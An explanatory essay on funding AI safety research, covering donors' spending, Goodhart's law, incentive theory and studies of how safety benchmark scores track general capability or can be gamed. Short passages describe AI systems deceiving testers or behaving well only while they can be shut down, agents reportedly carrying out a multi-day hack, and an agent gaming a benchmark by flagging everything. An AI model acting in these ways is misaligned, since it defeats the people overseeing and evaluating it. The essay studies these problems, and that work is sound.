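# Metrics for Funding AI Safety Research and the Distortions They Invite

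## Why funders want measures of safety research, and how measures go wrong

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that pursue aims their developers never intended. Philanthropists, governments and AI companies fund it in the hope of lowering that risk. They cannot measure the risk directly, so they rely on proxies, which are stand-ins they can count or grade, such as test scores, papers, the number of people trained or the opinions of experts. Funders can hardly do without proxies, but a proxy that was a fair guide often stops being one once money depends on it. Economists and statisticians have identified several ways this happens, most of which do not require anyone to cheat.

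### Who pays, and how much

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder in the field. It spends mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (drawing people into the field and training them) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. August 2026 alone accounted for $352 million. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) counts only technical safety research and reports $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. The funder's total for AI safety in 2025 therefore depends on the definition used, and the broader definition gives a figure more than twice as large.

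Other private donors give far less. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, as directing about $60 million in 2025. It lists $35 million for SFF, which spends the technology investor Jaan Tallinn's money, and $10 million for Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The bulletin's figures are often best guesses from public information.

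The best-documented government programme is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. "Alignment" here means getting AI systems to do what people intend and to stay under human control. According to the Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund has since grown to £27 million and received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, all of which call for a judgement about people or a forecast about work not yet done. They invited 101 applicants to write full proposals and helped them sharpen their plans, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the Institute's *The Alignment Project*.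 The Institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it plans other academic grants.

AI companies fund outside safety research and also employ safety researchers of their own. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, and Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company's assurance that its money would not influence which projects the Institute picked. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also back the Alignment Project. The companies' spending on their own researchers appears in none of the totals above and is hard to separate from ordinary product development. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit.

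These sums may soon look small. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values that commitment at $112 billion at the offer price. Employees have also made pledges, which the company matches, at three shares to one for longer-serving staff. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate of $23 billion from staff and $53 billion from the match. Anthropic has separately committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund.

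Anthropic's prospectus describes the co-founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, with recipients and dates still undecided, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027. The money is also not earmarked for safety research. Anthropic's examples of uses for its fund are help for workers displaced by AI, gifts to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to parts of the population. But even a small fraction would matter. If a tenth of the co-founders' pledge went to AI safety over ten years, that would be about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

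The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds a 26% stake in the company, which Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued at around $130 billion. In March 2026 the Foundation pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year, after an earlier, undated promise of $25 billion, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It gave $7.6 million in 2024. Safety competes with other causes for this money too. "AI resilience" is one of the Foundation's three initial priority programmes, and it covers biological threats and the protection of young users as well as model safety.

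People who can tell good safety research from bad are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. The *ai safety funder bulletin* estimates that in 2026 about 70 people at Coefficient Giving would handle $1 billion for AI safety, or about $14 million per person, while two people at the OpenAI Foundation would handle $250 million, or $125 million per person.

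One remedy is to make bigger decisions faster, as Coefficient Giving has done. It gave $160 million to a single new organisation, Resolution, for alignment research, and it took only 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into the field. Others hope for arrangements that need fewer grantmakers. Manifund, an online funding platform, ran an essay prize in 2026 on what systems might manage "the coming torrent of funding", and its suggested topics included mechanisms and incentive structures. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* announced the winners. Most such arrangements depend more on the measure, because they replace a grantmaker's opinion about a proposal with a result that someone can check or a verdict on finished work.

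### What a funder can pay for

An input is something a funder spends on research, such as money, salaries or computing time. An output is something the research produces, such as a paper, a tool or a trained person. The outcome is the resulting change in risk. For example, one of Coefficient Giving's early grants was an input of $250,000 in 2019 to a student-run summer programme that later became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS). MATS now trains several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Both figures describe outputs. The outcome is how much safer the world is because of these people, if at all, and nobody has a figure for that.

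The same letter from Coefficient Giving's chief executive shows how much this differs from other kinds of philanthropy. Coefficient Giving claims that its global health grants have saved more than 100,000 lives. For AI safety, it claims to have jump-started a field and supported people who went on to do field-defining work. Both claims may be fair, but only the first is about an outcome.

Even with a reliable gauge of AI risk, a funder would struggle to measure its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without its money. Suppose AI systems in 2035 turn out to be well-behaved. Dozens of research programmes will have contributed, or will claim to have, and some of the work would have gone ahead with other funding. The funder could not tell from a fall in total risk which of its grants had caused it.

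Funders also choose when to pay, and this determines how much a measure has to bear.

- Push funding pays in advance for people or projects, as an ordinary grant does. The $160 million for Resolution is push funding.
- In pull funding, the funder promises money in advance and pays only for a result. A foundation might offer $5 million to the first team that can reliably pick out, from a set of AI models, the ones that somebody has trained to deceive. A purchase commitment, which is a promise to buy a product that meets a set specification, belongs here as well.
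- Retroactive funding rewards work after the fact, without a detailed target beforehand. A foundation might decide in 2030 that a method from 2026 had proved valuable and send its inventors a cheque. Impact certificates, tradable claims to the credit for such work, are one proposed way of organising this.

Under push funding, a grantmaker who distrusts a number can overrule it. Under pull funding, the funder awards money by the number or other criterion it announced, and breaks its promise if it changes that criterion afterwards. Under retroactive funding, judges can use discretion and hindsight, but researchers and their backers have to guess years ahead what those judges will like. Pull and retroactive funding still require experts, who write criteria or assess results instead of reading proposals.

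### Why safety in particular is hard to measure

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Coefficient Giving grew, gave the standard account of the problem in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). When engineers crash test cars, he writes, the results give them a pretty good idea of what would happen in a real crash, and a problem they miss usually leads to a handful of accidents and a recall. He wishes AI safety research worked the same way, so that a developer could test a system, change the method if the test went badly, and relax if it went well. He gives four reasons why a good test result might not justify relaxing.

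He names one after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation. Suppose researchers change how they train a system and then catch it deceiving people less often. The lower count of incidents could mean that the system has become more honest, better at deceiving people, or better at working out when it would get caught.

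The King Lear problem takes its name from Shakespeare's king. Two of his daughters flattered him while he was deciding on their inheritance and turned on him once they had it. Testers have similar power over an AI system because they can still modify it or shut it down. Its behavior in testing may therefore be a poor guide to how it would behave with a real chance to take control, and no one can run a clean test of that situation.

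The lab mice problem is that the systems available for study may lack the abilities that would make future ones dangerous, so studying them is like doing medical research for humans only on mice. This reason is more dated than the others. Karnofsky wrote that few systems seemed to deceive or manipulate their supervisors, and he expected this to be temporary. In 2026 OpenAI agents carried out a coordinated, multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Coefficient Giving, the chief scientist of one of its grantees, Redwood Research, helped to investigate. Researchers now have plenty of misbehaviour to examine, but there is still a gap between the systems they can study and the later ones they worry about.

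The last reason is the first contact problem. Systems far more capable than people might reason or coordinate in ways that nothing has prepared us for. Methods that worked on human-level systems could then fail without our noticing.

These are arguments from analogy, and they do not apply to every kind of safety. Karnofsky says that testing a system for toxic language is relatively straightforward. He also says that the Armstrong problem in particular could be weakened by research on interpretability, which tries to read what a system is computing rather than how it behaves, and on supervision schemes with random audits. His argument does establish that where the stakes are highest, funders lack the usual remedy for a doubtful proxy, which is to check it occasionally against the real outcome. A school that doubts its exams can follow its pupils into working life, but a funder of research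 on AI takeover has no equivalent check, because it would mean exposing people to the danger the research is meant to prevent.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it for purposes of control. The American social scientist Donald Campbell, writing about public institutions, argued that the more a quantitative indicator counts in decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". People often treat these two laws as one, but Campbell's is more alarming for research. Goodhart's law in its original form implies that a funder would lose a useful statistical relationship and be left ill-informed, while Campbell's implies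 that the research itself may also get worse.

Neither man explained his law formally. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that usually share that name. In the paper's set-up, a decision-maker cannot observe its goal G, so it acts on a metric M instead and accepts whatever scores above some threshold.

The regressional variant is the simplest, and no choice of metric avoids it altogether. If a score consists of true value plus error, then picking high scores also means picking large errors. Say that a project's score is S = V + E, where the value V and the error E are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The expected value of a project with score s is then

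E[V | S = s] = s × Cov(V, S) / Var(S) = s × σ² / 2σ² = s/2.

V and E have the same distribution and add up to s, so by symmetry each is half of s on average, the same answer the algebra gives. A project that scores 3 has an expected value of 1.5. If the variances differ, V's expected share of the score is the variance of V divided by the sum of the two variances. When the errors have three times the variance of the values, the expected value is a quarter of the score.

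Consider a whole portfolio at a fund that accepts 7.5% of its applicants, about the rate at the Alignment Project, and assume that a single round of reviewers' scores fits the model. In units of σ, the accepted projects would have an average score of 2.67 and an average true value of 1.33, so the portfolio would look twice as good as it is. Error-free scores would have raised the average true value to 1.89, so the fund loses about 30% of the value it could have had. It still does far better than a lottery, which would average zero, and a higher score still means a higher expected value. Regressional error is therefore a reason to discount scores and to spend more on accurate ones, but not to discard them.

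In the extremal variant, a relationship that held over the ordinary range fails at the far end. A funder might notice that among grants of up to £1 million, the larger ones produced proportionately more good work, and then assume the same of a $160 million grant, which the earlier data don't support. The relationship can fail because it was only ever an approximation or because conditions at the extreme are different. Total grants are an example of the second problem. Coefficient Giving calls its own dollar figures "a proxy" for the number of exciting opportunities it is finding, and adds that it puts impact before moving money when the two conflict. While money is tight and a funder turns down good proposals, the sum it commits may well track the supply of good projects. If tens of billions of dollars arrive and donors are in a hurry, the sum may mostly reflect how quickly they want to give.

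The causal variant arises when a funder acts on the metric, or on something that feeds into it, and breaks the link that made it informative. Suppose that better training programmes place more of their graduates in safety jobs. A funder who decides to raise placements might pay safety organisations to hire graduates. Placements would then rise without any change in the teaching, and the placement rate would no longer indicate which programmes are good, even though no one had deceived anyone. A similar problem arises when something other than safety also drives a score. On a number of safety benchmarks, which are fixed tests meant to capture some safety property, models do better simply because they are more capable in general. Researchers call this pattern capabilities correlation.

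Only the adversarial variant involves other people's aims. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it in two, according to whether the decision-maker offers an incentive. Even without an incentive, an applicant can exploit a metric that it knows about. In their simple model, the funder's metric is the funder's goal plus some irrelevant quality X, and the applicant favours options in which X and its own benefit are both high. Suppose a company has fifty projects to make its models more capable, and it submits the five that happen to sound most like safety work. The funder picks the proposals that sound most like safety work and ends up paying for the company's priorities. This is one form of safetywashing, which means presenting general capability gains, or work with no particular safety value, as progress on safety.

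When a measure goes wrong because people are rewarded for it, economists call the result a cobra effect. The name comes from a story (possibly untrue) about colonial India, where the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people bred them to collect it. Similarly, a funder might pay a team for each flaw it finds in an AI model. The team could find more flaws by looking harder, but it could also report one flaw in twelve slightly different forms, or build test models with flaws that are easy to find.

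Gaming means deliberately raising a measure without serving the goal, and it belongs to the adversarial variant. Distortion is broader and includes honest people whose effort drifts toward whatever the funder counts. The distinction matters in practice because audits and penalties can deter gaming but don't address unintended distortion.

### When only part of the work is measurable

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom developed a theory of honest drift in 1991, when they asked how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts, only some of which can be measured. Their standard example is a schoolteacher, whose pupils' test scores reflect basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. Earlier theories of incentive pay had mostly dealt with a single task, and the main argument against a large bonus was that a noisy measure would make the worker's pay depend partly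 on luck.

Translated to research, the model runs as follows. A funder cannot see how a researcher spends effort. It sees a noisy measure of one task and nothing usable about the other. It offers a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate α for each unit of the measured result. The researcher, who dislikes risk and finds additional effort increasingly costly, then divides effort in whatever way suits them best at that rate. The funder anticipates this when it sets α, and the best rate turns out to be

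α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what the funder gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, respectively. r is the researcher's risk aversion, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the measure. The C terms describe how the cost of effort rises. C₁₂ matters most, and it is positive when effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, as it does for anyone with limited time.

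The denominator reflects the older argument that the bonus should be weaker when the measure is noisy. The subtraction in the numerator is new, and it lowers the bonus to account for the unmeasured work that the bonus drives out. If that work matters enough, the best rate is zero or negative, even if the funder can measure the rewarded task perfectly.

A numerical example, simpler than the full model, shows the size of the effect. A researcher divides 10 units of effort between measured work *a*, such as running experiments that yield a benchmark score, and unmeasured work *b*, such as checking whether the benchmark means anything. The value of the research is √(ab), so each kind of work is worthless without the other.

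| Measured work *a* | Unmeasured work *b* | What the funder sees | Value √(ab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.0 |

Under a flat salary, a researcher who cares even slightly about the result will choose a split of 5 and 5. A bonus on *a* that moves the split to 9 and 1 raises the measure by 80% and cuts the value by 40%. To the funder, the programme seems to be going very well. Moving only as far as 7 and 3 cuts the value by less than a tenth, which may be why mild incentives so often appear harmless.

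The result depends on assumptions, most of which a funder can check against its own situation. The example assumes that total effort is fixed at 10. If the bonus also made people work harder, the result could change, but at a split of 9 to 1 the researcher would need nearly 17 units of effort, two thirds more than before, to get back to a value of 5. The example also assumes that the two kinds of work are equally important and that neither can replace the other. If value were a + b, every split would be worth 10 and the bonus would do no harm. If the measured work had nine tenths of the weight, so that value was a^0.9 × b^0.1, the best split would be 9 and 1, with a value of 7.2 compared with 5 for an even split.

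The case also depends on researchers responding to little besides the bonus, which is doubtful in this field. Coefficient Giving says that it competes for staff with AI companies where the same people could earn millions of dollars a year, and it still manages to hire. People who turn down that pay presumably care about more than money, and they might keep doing unmeasured work out of conviction. But a funder shouldn't rely on this too heavily, since a researcher whose next grant depends on a score may have to choose between that work and having a laboratory.

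Strong incentives still make sense when the measure covers nearly everything the funder wants, or when doing the measured work well makes the rest easier. They can also make sense when people would otherwise do very little. A proof of a precisely stated theorem comes close to covering everything the funder wants, provided the funder asked for the right theorem. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job, so that different people do the tasks that are easy to measure and the tasks that are hard to measure. A funder could pay one team for each experiment it re-runs from other groups, with a report on whether the result replicates, and pay another team a flat salary to work out which experiments are worth running.

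## Scores on safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark scores a model's answers to a set of questions or tasks so that researchers can compare it with other models. TruthfulQA, for example, consists of 817 questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions, and a model scores well by not repeating them. Of the proxies available to a funder, these scores are the most like the crash tests Karnofsky wished for, because anyone can run a benchmark as often as they like.

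The main argument for letting benchmarks guide research and money is that once someone has turned a vague goal into a number, people who have never met can all work on it without taking one another's word for how much progress they have made. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) makes this case briefly, describing a benchmark as an implicit competition between developers and a source of information for policymakers, and noting that popular benchmarks affect where effort and funding go. The idea for the paper came from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who has built several widely used benchmarks. Its epigraph quotes the computer scientist David Patterson, "For better or worse, benchmarks shape a field", but most of the paper is about the harmful effects.

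A funder can pay for new benchmarks through grants or prizes, treat a better score as evidence in a grant application, or pay directly for an improvement on a named test. Companies already have a reputational stake, since they publish safety scores when they release models. All of these arrangements depend on a higher score meaning a safer model, and Ren and colleagues examined one reason it might not.

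### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

Ren and colleagues needed a single measure of general ability to find out how many safety scores simply follow it. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks in areas such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put these scores in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with more spread-out scores would not count for more.

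They then applied principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most, called the first principal component, or PC₁. The capabilities score of model *i* is its row of results multiplied by those weights, (B · PC₁)ᵢ. The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variation, much more than any single combination would if models had a dozen unrelated kinds of ability. For 27 base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in conversation, the figure was 78.3%.

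The last step was to run the same models on each safety benchmark, reverse scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the safety and capabilities scores. This correlation depends only on how the models rank on each score. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

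Here is the whole procedure for five invented models, with two ability tests and three safety tests.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks | Ignorance of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −1.87 | 35 | 70 | 90 |
| B | 30 | 60 | −0.58 | 48 | 40 | 85 |
| C | 50 | 50 | −0.50 | 61 | 75 | 70 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 0.79 | 55 | 52 | 74 |
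| E | 90 | 80 | 2.15 | 82 | 60 | 40 |

When scores on two ability tests rise together, the first component weights the tests equally, so a model's capabilities score is the sum of its two rescaled results divided by √2. Model A is 1.22 standard deviations below average in maths and 1.41 below in reading, so its capabilities score is (−1.22 − 1.41)/√2, or about −1.87. The first component accounts for 93% of the variance in this example, more than in the real data.

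When no two models tie, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On truthfulness the order matches the capabilities order except that C and D have swapped places, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training, Σd² = 22 and ρ = −0.1. For ignorance of weapons, Σd² = 38 and ρ = −0.9. A company could raise its truthfulness score by training a bigger model and doing no safety research at all. The same strategy would do nothing reliable for jailbreaks, and it would make the weapons score worse.

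Ren and colleagues express these correlations as percentages and count anything below 40% as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much of the same material. The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

### Half the benchmarks followed ability

Ren and colleagues counted around half of the safety benchmarks they studied as closely correlated with general ability. The table shows some of their results for chat models.

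| Benchmark | What a high score should reflect | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger systems) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer, as graded by a model | 78.7% |
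| LMSYS Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer, by users' votes | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| RuLES, red-team part | Keeping to rules when a user tries to subvert them | 16.1% |
| HarmBench, GCG attack | Resisting machine-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinions | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88.6% |

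QuALITY has the highest figure of any complete language benchmark in the study, though one part of HaluEval, a test of spotting invented statements in dialogue, is slightly higher at 89.2%. WMDP has the lowest, which its design almost guarantees, because it tests for hazardous knowledge and models that know more in general also know more about hazards. The more capable models in this group were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. This sycophancy result is more informative than the WMDP one because nothing about the test guarantees it.

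Developers have used both MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as measures of alignment. People like competent assistants, so a test of what people like largely measures competence. A model's training compute had a 79.8% correlation with its MT-Bench score, about as strong as the capabilities score's correlation.

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to which group it belongs in. AdvGLUE tests robustness to attack by adding typos, paraphrases and misleading sentences to ordinary language tasks. Its capabilities correlation was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the ordinary tasks alone. Psychologists use the term "jangle fallacy" for assuming that two things differ because they have different names. BBQ, a test of social bias, has two parts. In one, the question doesn't contain enough information to answer, and a biased model will fill the gap with a stereotype. That part had a correlation of −37.3%. In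 the other, the answer is in the text, so ordinary reading comprehension is enough, and the correlation was 76.8%. BBQ includes the second part only for comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported it as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

The scoring formula can have just as large an effect. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. For a model that always states confidence c and is right with frequency p, the part concerning its chosen answer comes to

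(p − c)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always assigns 85% confidence to its answers. Its score is 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. Another model is right 70% of the time and always assigns 70% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, nearly four times worse. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that keeps only the calibration term. The Brier score is still a reasonable way to compare calibration techniques on a single model, since the model's accuracy stays roughly the same.

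Ren and colleagues describe three ways safetywashing happens. Work by a well-known safety team passes as safety work by association, companies report correlated metrics to look responsible, and researchers describe capabilities work as safety work because grantmakers will pay for it. All three are plausible, and a funder should worry especially about the last. The paper shows that safetywashing is possible but doesn't estimate how often it happens.

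All of these figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, and the main analysis left out closed models such as GPT-4o. Leading systems in 2026 are far more capable. There is some reason to expect that the correlations have changed, because one in the paper probably did. ANLI is a set of language problems that researchers chose because they fooled the best models of the time. Ren and colleagues think it may once have measured something distinct from general capabilities, but by 2024 its capabilities correlation was 81.5%.

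### What a correlation can tell a funder

A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capabilities. If a hospital uses an AI system to answer questions about drugs, false answers are dangerous whether or not bigger models give fewer of them. The correlation is relevant to whether the problem needs outside money. Ren and colleagues argue that computing power will keep getting cheaper, so safety researchers should leave alone the flaws that larger models are likely to fix and work on the ones that will persist or get worse. This is a good argument for a philanthropist who cares about counterfactual impact, but it assumes that the trend will continue in models much stronger than those tested, where extremal failures occur, and that the improvement will be large enough and come soon enough.

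The correlation could also be partly a result of safety work. Companies that train the most capable models may also spend the most on making them truthful, so ability and truthfulness would rise together even if neither caused the other. Base models offer a partial check because they have had much less training for truthfulness. Among them, TruthfulQA scores had a 69.7% correlation with ability, lower than the 81.2% for chat models but still high. Ability therefore probably explains most of the correlation on TruthfulQA.

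A low correlation is even weaker evidence that a test is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Random numbers have no correlation with ability, and the more random error a real test contains, the lower its measured correlation with ability will be. Suppose the true correlation between a property and ability is 0.8, but three quarters of the variation in the test's scores is random error. The measured correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.25 = 0.4, at the edge of what Ren and colleagues call low. A more careful version of the same test would have less error and a higher correlation, so it would look worse by this standard.

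The 40% line is also imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is statistically compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 70%, and the real uncertainty is larger because many of the models come from the same few families. The choice of models also matters for some benchmarks. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation of −31.4% among chat models and −79.2% among base models. For IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the figures were 57.8% and 16.6%. Ren and colleagues say their results don't change markedly when they use base models, which is right for many of the best-known benchmarks but not for these two. Anyone who wants a benchmark to fall on a particular side of the line therefore has some room to get that result by choosing which models to test.

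For a research funder, the most serious limitation is that the correlation compares different models, whereas a safety technique changes one model at a time. In the five-model example, suppose a new training method adds 10 points of truthfulness to every model and leaves ability unchanged. The models stay in the same order, so the correlation is still 0.9. The benchmark shows exactly the kind of improvement a safety funder wants, but a funder who had ruled out benchmarks with high correlations would never have seen the result.

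A better test of a research project is to apply its technique to a fixed model and report both safety and ability before and after. Ren and colleagues discuss this practice but doubt it will last. They say early measures of robustness in image recognition controlled for general ability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. They think that once a safety benchmark becomes popular, pressure to improve scores by any available means will weaken norms about its proper use. That may be true of norms among researchers, but a funder can require the before-and-after comparison in a grant agreement and withhold payment if the results are missing.

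### If funders paid only for decorrelated benchmarks

Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of new safety benchmarks report capabilities correlations and look for properties that are separate from ability. This is sensible advice for designing a test, but if funding depended on a low correlation, people would start targeting the correlation itself, which would create new distortions.

In their results, when chat models write their own answers to TruthfulQA instead of choosing from a list, the score for truthfulness alone has a correlation of only 32.8%, low enough to qualify. But this score counts a reply of "I have no comment" as truthful. When the score also takes account of whether answers are informative, the correlation rises to 72.9%. A rule that favoured low correlations would therefore favour the truthfulness-only score, on which a model can do well by giving useless answers.

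The same problem affects tests of refusal and of dangerous knowledge. A model that refuses every request will pass nearly any jailbreak test, and a model that knows nothing will appear very safe on WMDP. Benchmark designers can guard against this by measuring usefulness alongside safety. However, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that can use tools and take actions such as sending emails) and found that 24 report safety alone.

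Honest researchers would also drift away from some hard problems. Scalable oversight is the study of how people could supervise systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues examined two datasets for it, QuALITY and GPQA, and found correlations with general capabilities of 88.8% and 77.7%, so both are poor measures of progress in oversight. But larger models will not necessarily solve the problem of overseeing larger models. If funders excluded the whole area because these tests are poor, they would neglect an important problem.

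A successful safety technique could also make a benchmark ineligible for funding. If a training technique made models more resistant to attack the larger they got, Ren and colleagues would count it as a triumph, since the problem would shrink as models grew and researchers could move on to something else. But as developers adopted the technique, resistance to attack would become correlated with ability, and the benchmark used to show that the technique worked would no longer qualify. A funder could avoid this by fixing the list of eligible benchmarks at the start of each grant.

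### From refusal rates to risk

A safety benchmark whose scores are unrelated to ability can still lack construct validity, because the scores may also be unrelated to harm. Most of the research on safety benchmarks from 2026 is about the gap between scores and harm.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues compared 210 safety benchmarks with practice in safety engineering, where risk combines the probability of a failure with its severity. They judged that 170 of the benchmarks (81%) tested only for familiar kinds of harm with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Only two tested for dangers that nobody had anticipated. About 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, so a rude remark and instructions for a weapon could each count as one failure. Just 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled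 reason for their levels.

This review describes how people build benchmarks, and it can't tell a funder how wrong any particular score is. But Yu and colleagues also propose a correction that shows how far a pass rate can be from a rate of harm. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real requests that belong to that category:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

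They apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of their four published results don't follow from the formula. The table converts everything to unrefused requests per million queries and adds a recalculation.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Per million, as published | Per million, recalculated |
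|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 11,500 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1,200 | 9,010 |

The published figure for violence uses the prevalence of sexual content (0.194 × 0.0593 = 0.0115), and vice versa. If the prevalences themselves are labeled correctly, sexual content is the most common failure, about six times as common as violence, whereas the published numbers put violence far ahead. Adjusting for prevalence still makes a large difference after this correction. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse sexual requests about seven times as often as requests concerning self-harm, but after adjusting for how often people make each kind of request, the ratio is about 800.

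Used alone, the adjusted figures would mislead a funder in a different way. Sexual content accounts for about 85% of the unrefused requests, but few people would want to spend 85% of a safety budget on it. One answer that helps someone build a biological weapon could matter more than all the others combined, and such requests are presumably very rare. Yu and colleagues therefore want the calculation to include severity. However, benchmark designers have done less to justify their estimates of severity than any other part of the calculation, and there are almost no past cases of the worst harms to draw on.

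### Gameable scores and unstable rankings

The evidence for AI agents is more direct. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four benchmarks with the official code on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo measure whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has planted in the material it reads (prompt injection). AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent will carry out.

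The headline score for R-Judge turned out to be easy to game. It is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time, without reading anything, therefore has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

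Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than the program that reads nothing, with F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records, more than any other model, but its score of 0.702 was barely higher than that program's. A team whose funding depended on F1 could gain more by making its model flag everything as unsafe than by making it better at telling the records apart, and an AI agent set to raise the score might well do the same.

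Whether this benchmark meets Ren and colleagues' criterion of a low correlation with capabilities depends on the metric used. F1 fails, with a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a general knowledge test. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly clears, had a correlation of just 0.16 and would pass easily, but a program that always answers "safe" gets a perfect score on it. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on the safe and unsafe records, is the hardest of the three to cheat, because a program that always answers "safe" or always answers "unsafe" scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.71, so a funder who insisted on a low capabilities correlation would have ended up with a worse measure on this benchmark.

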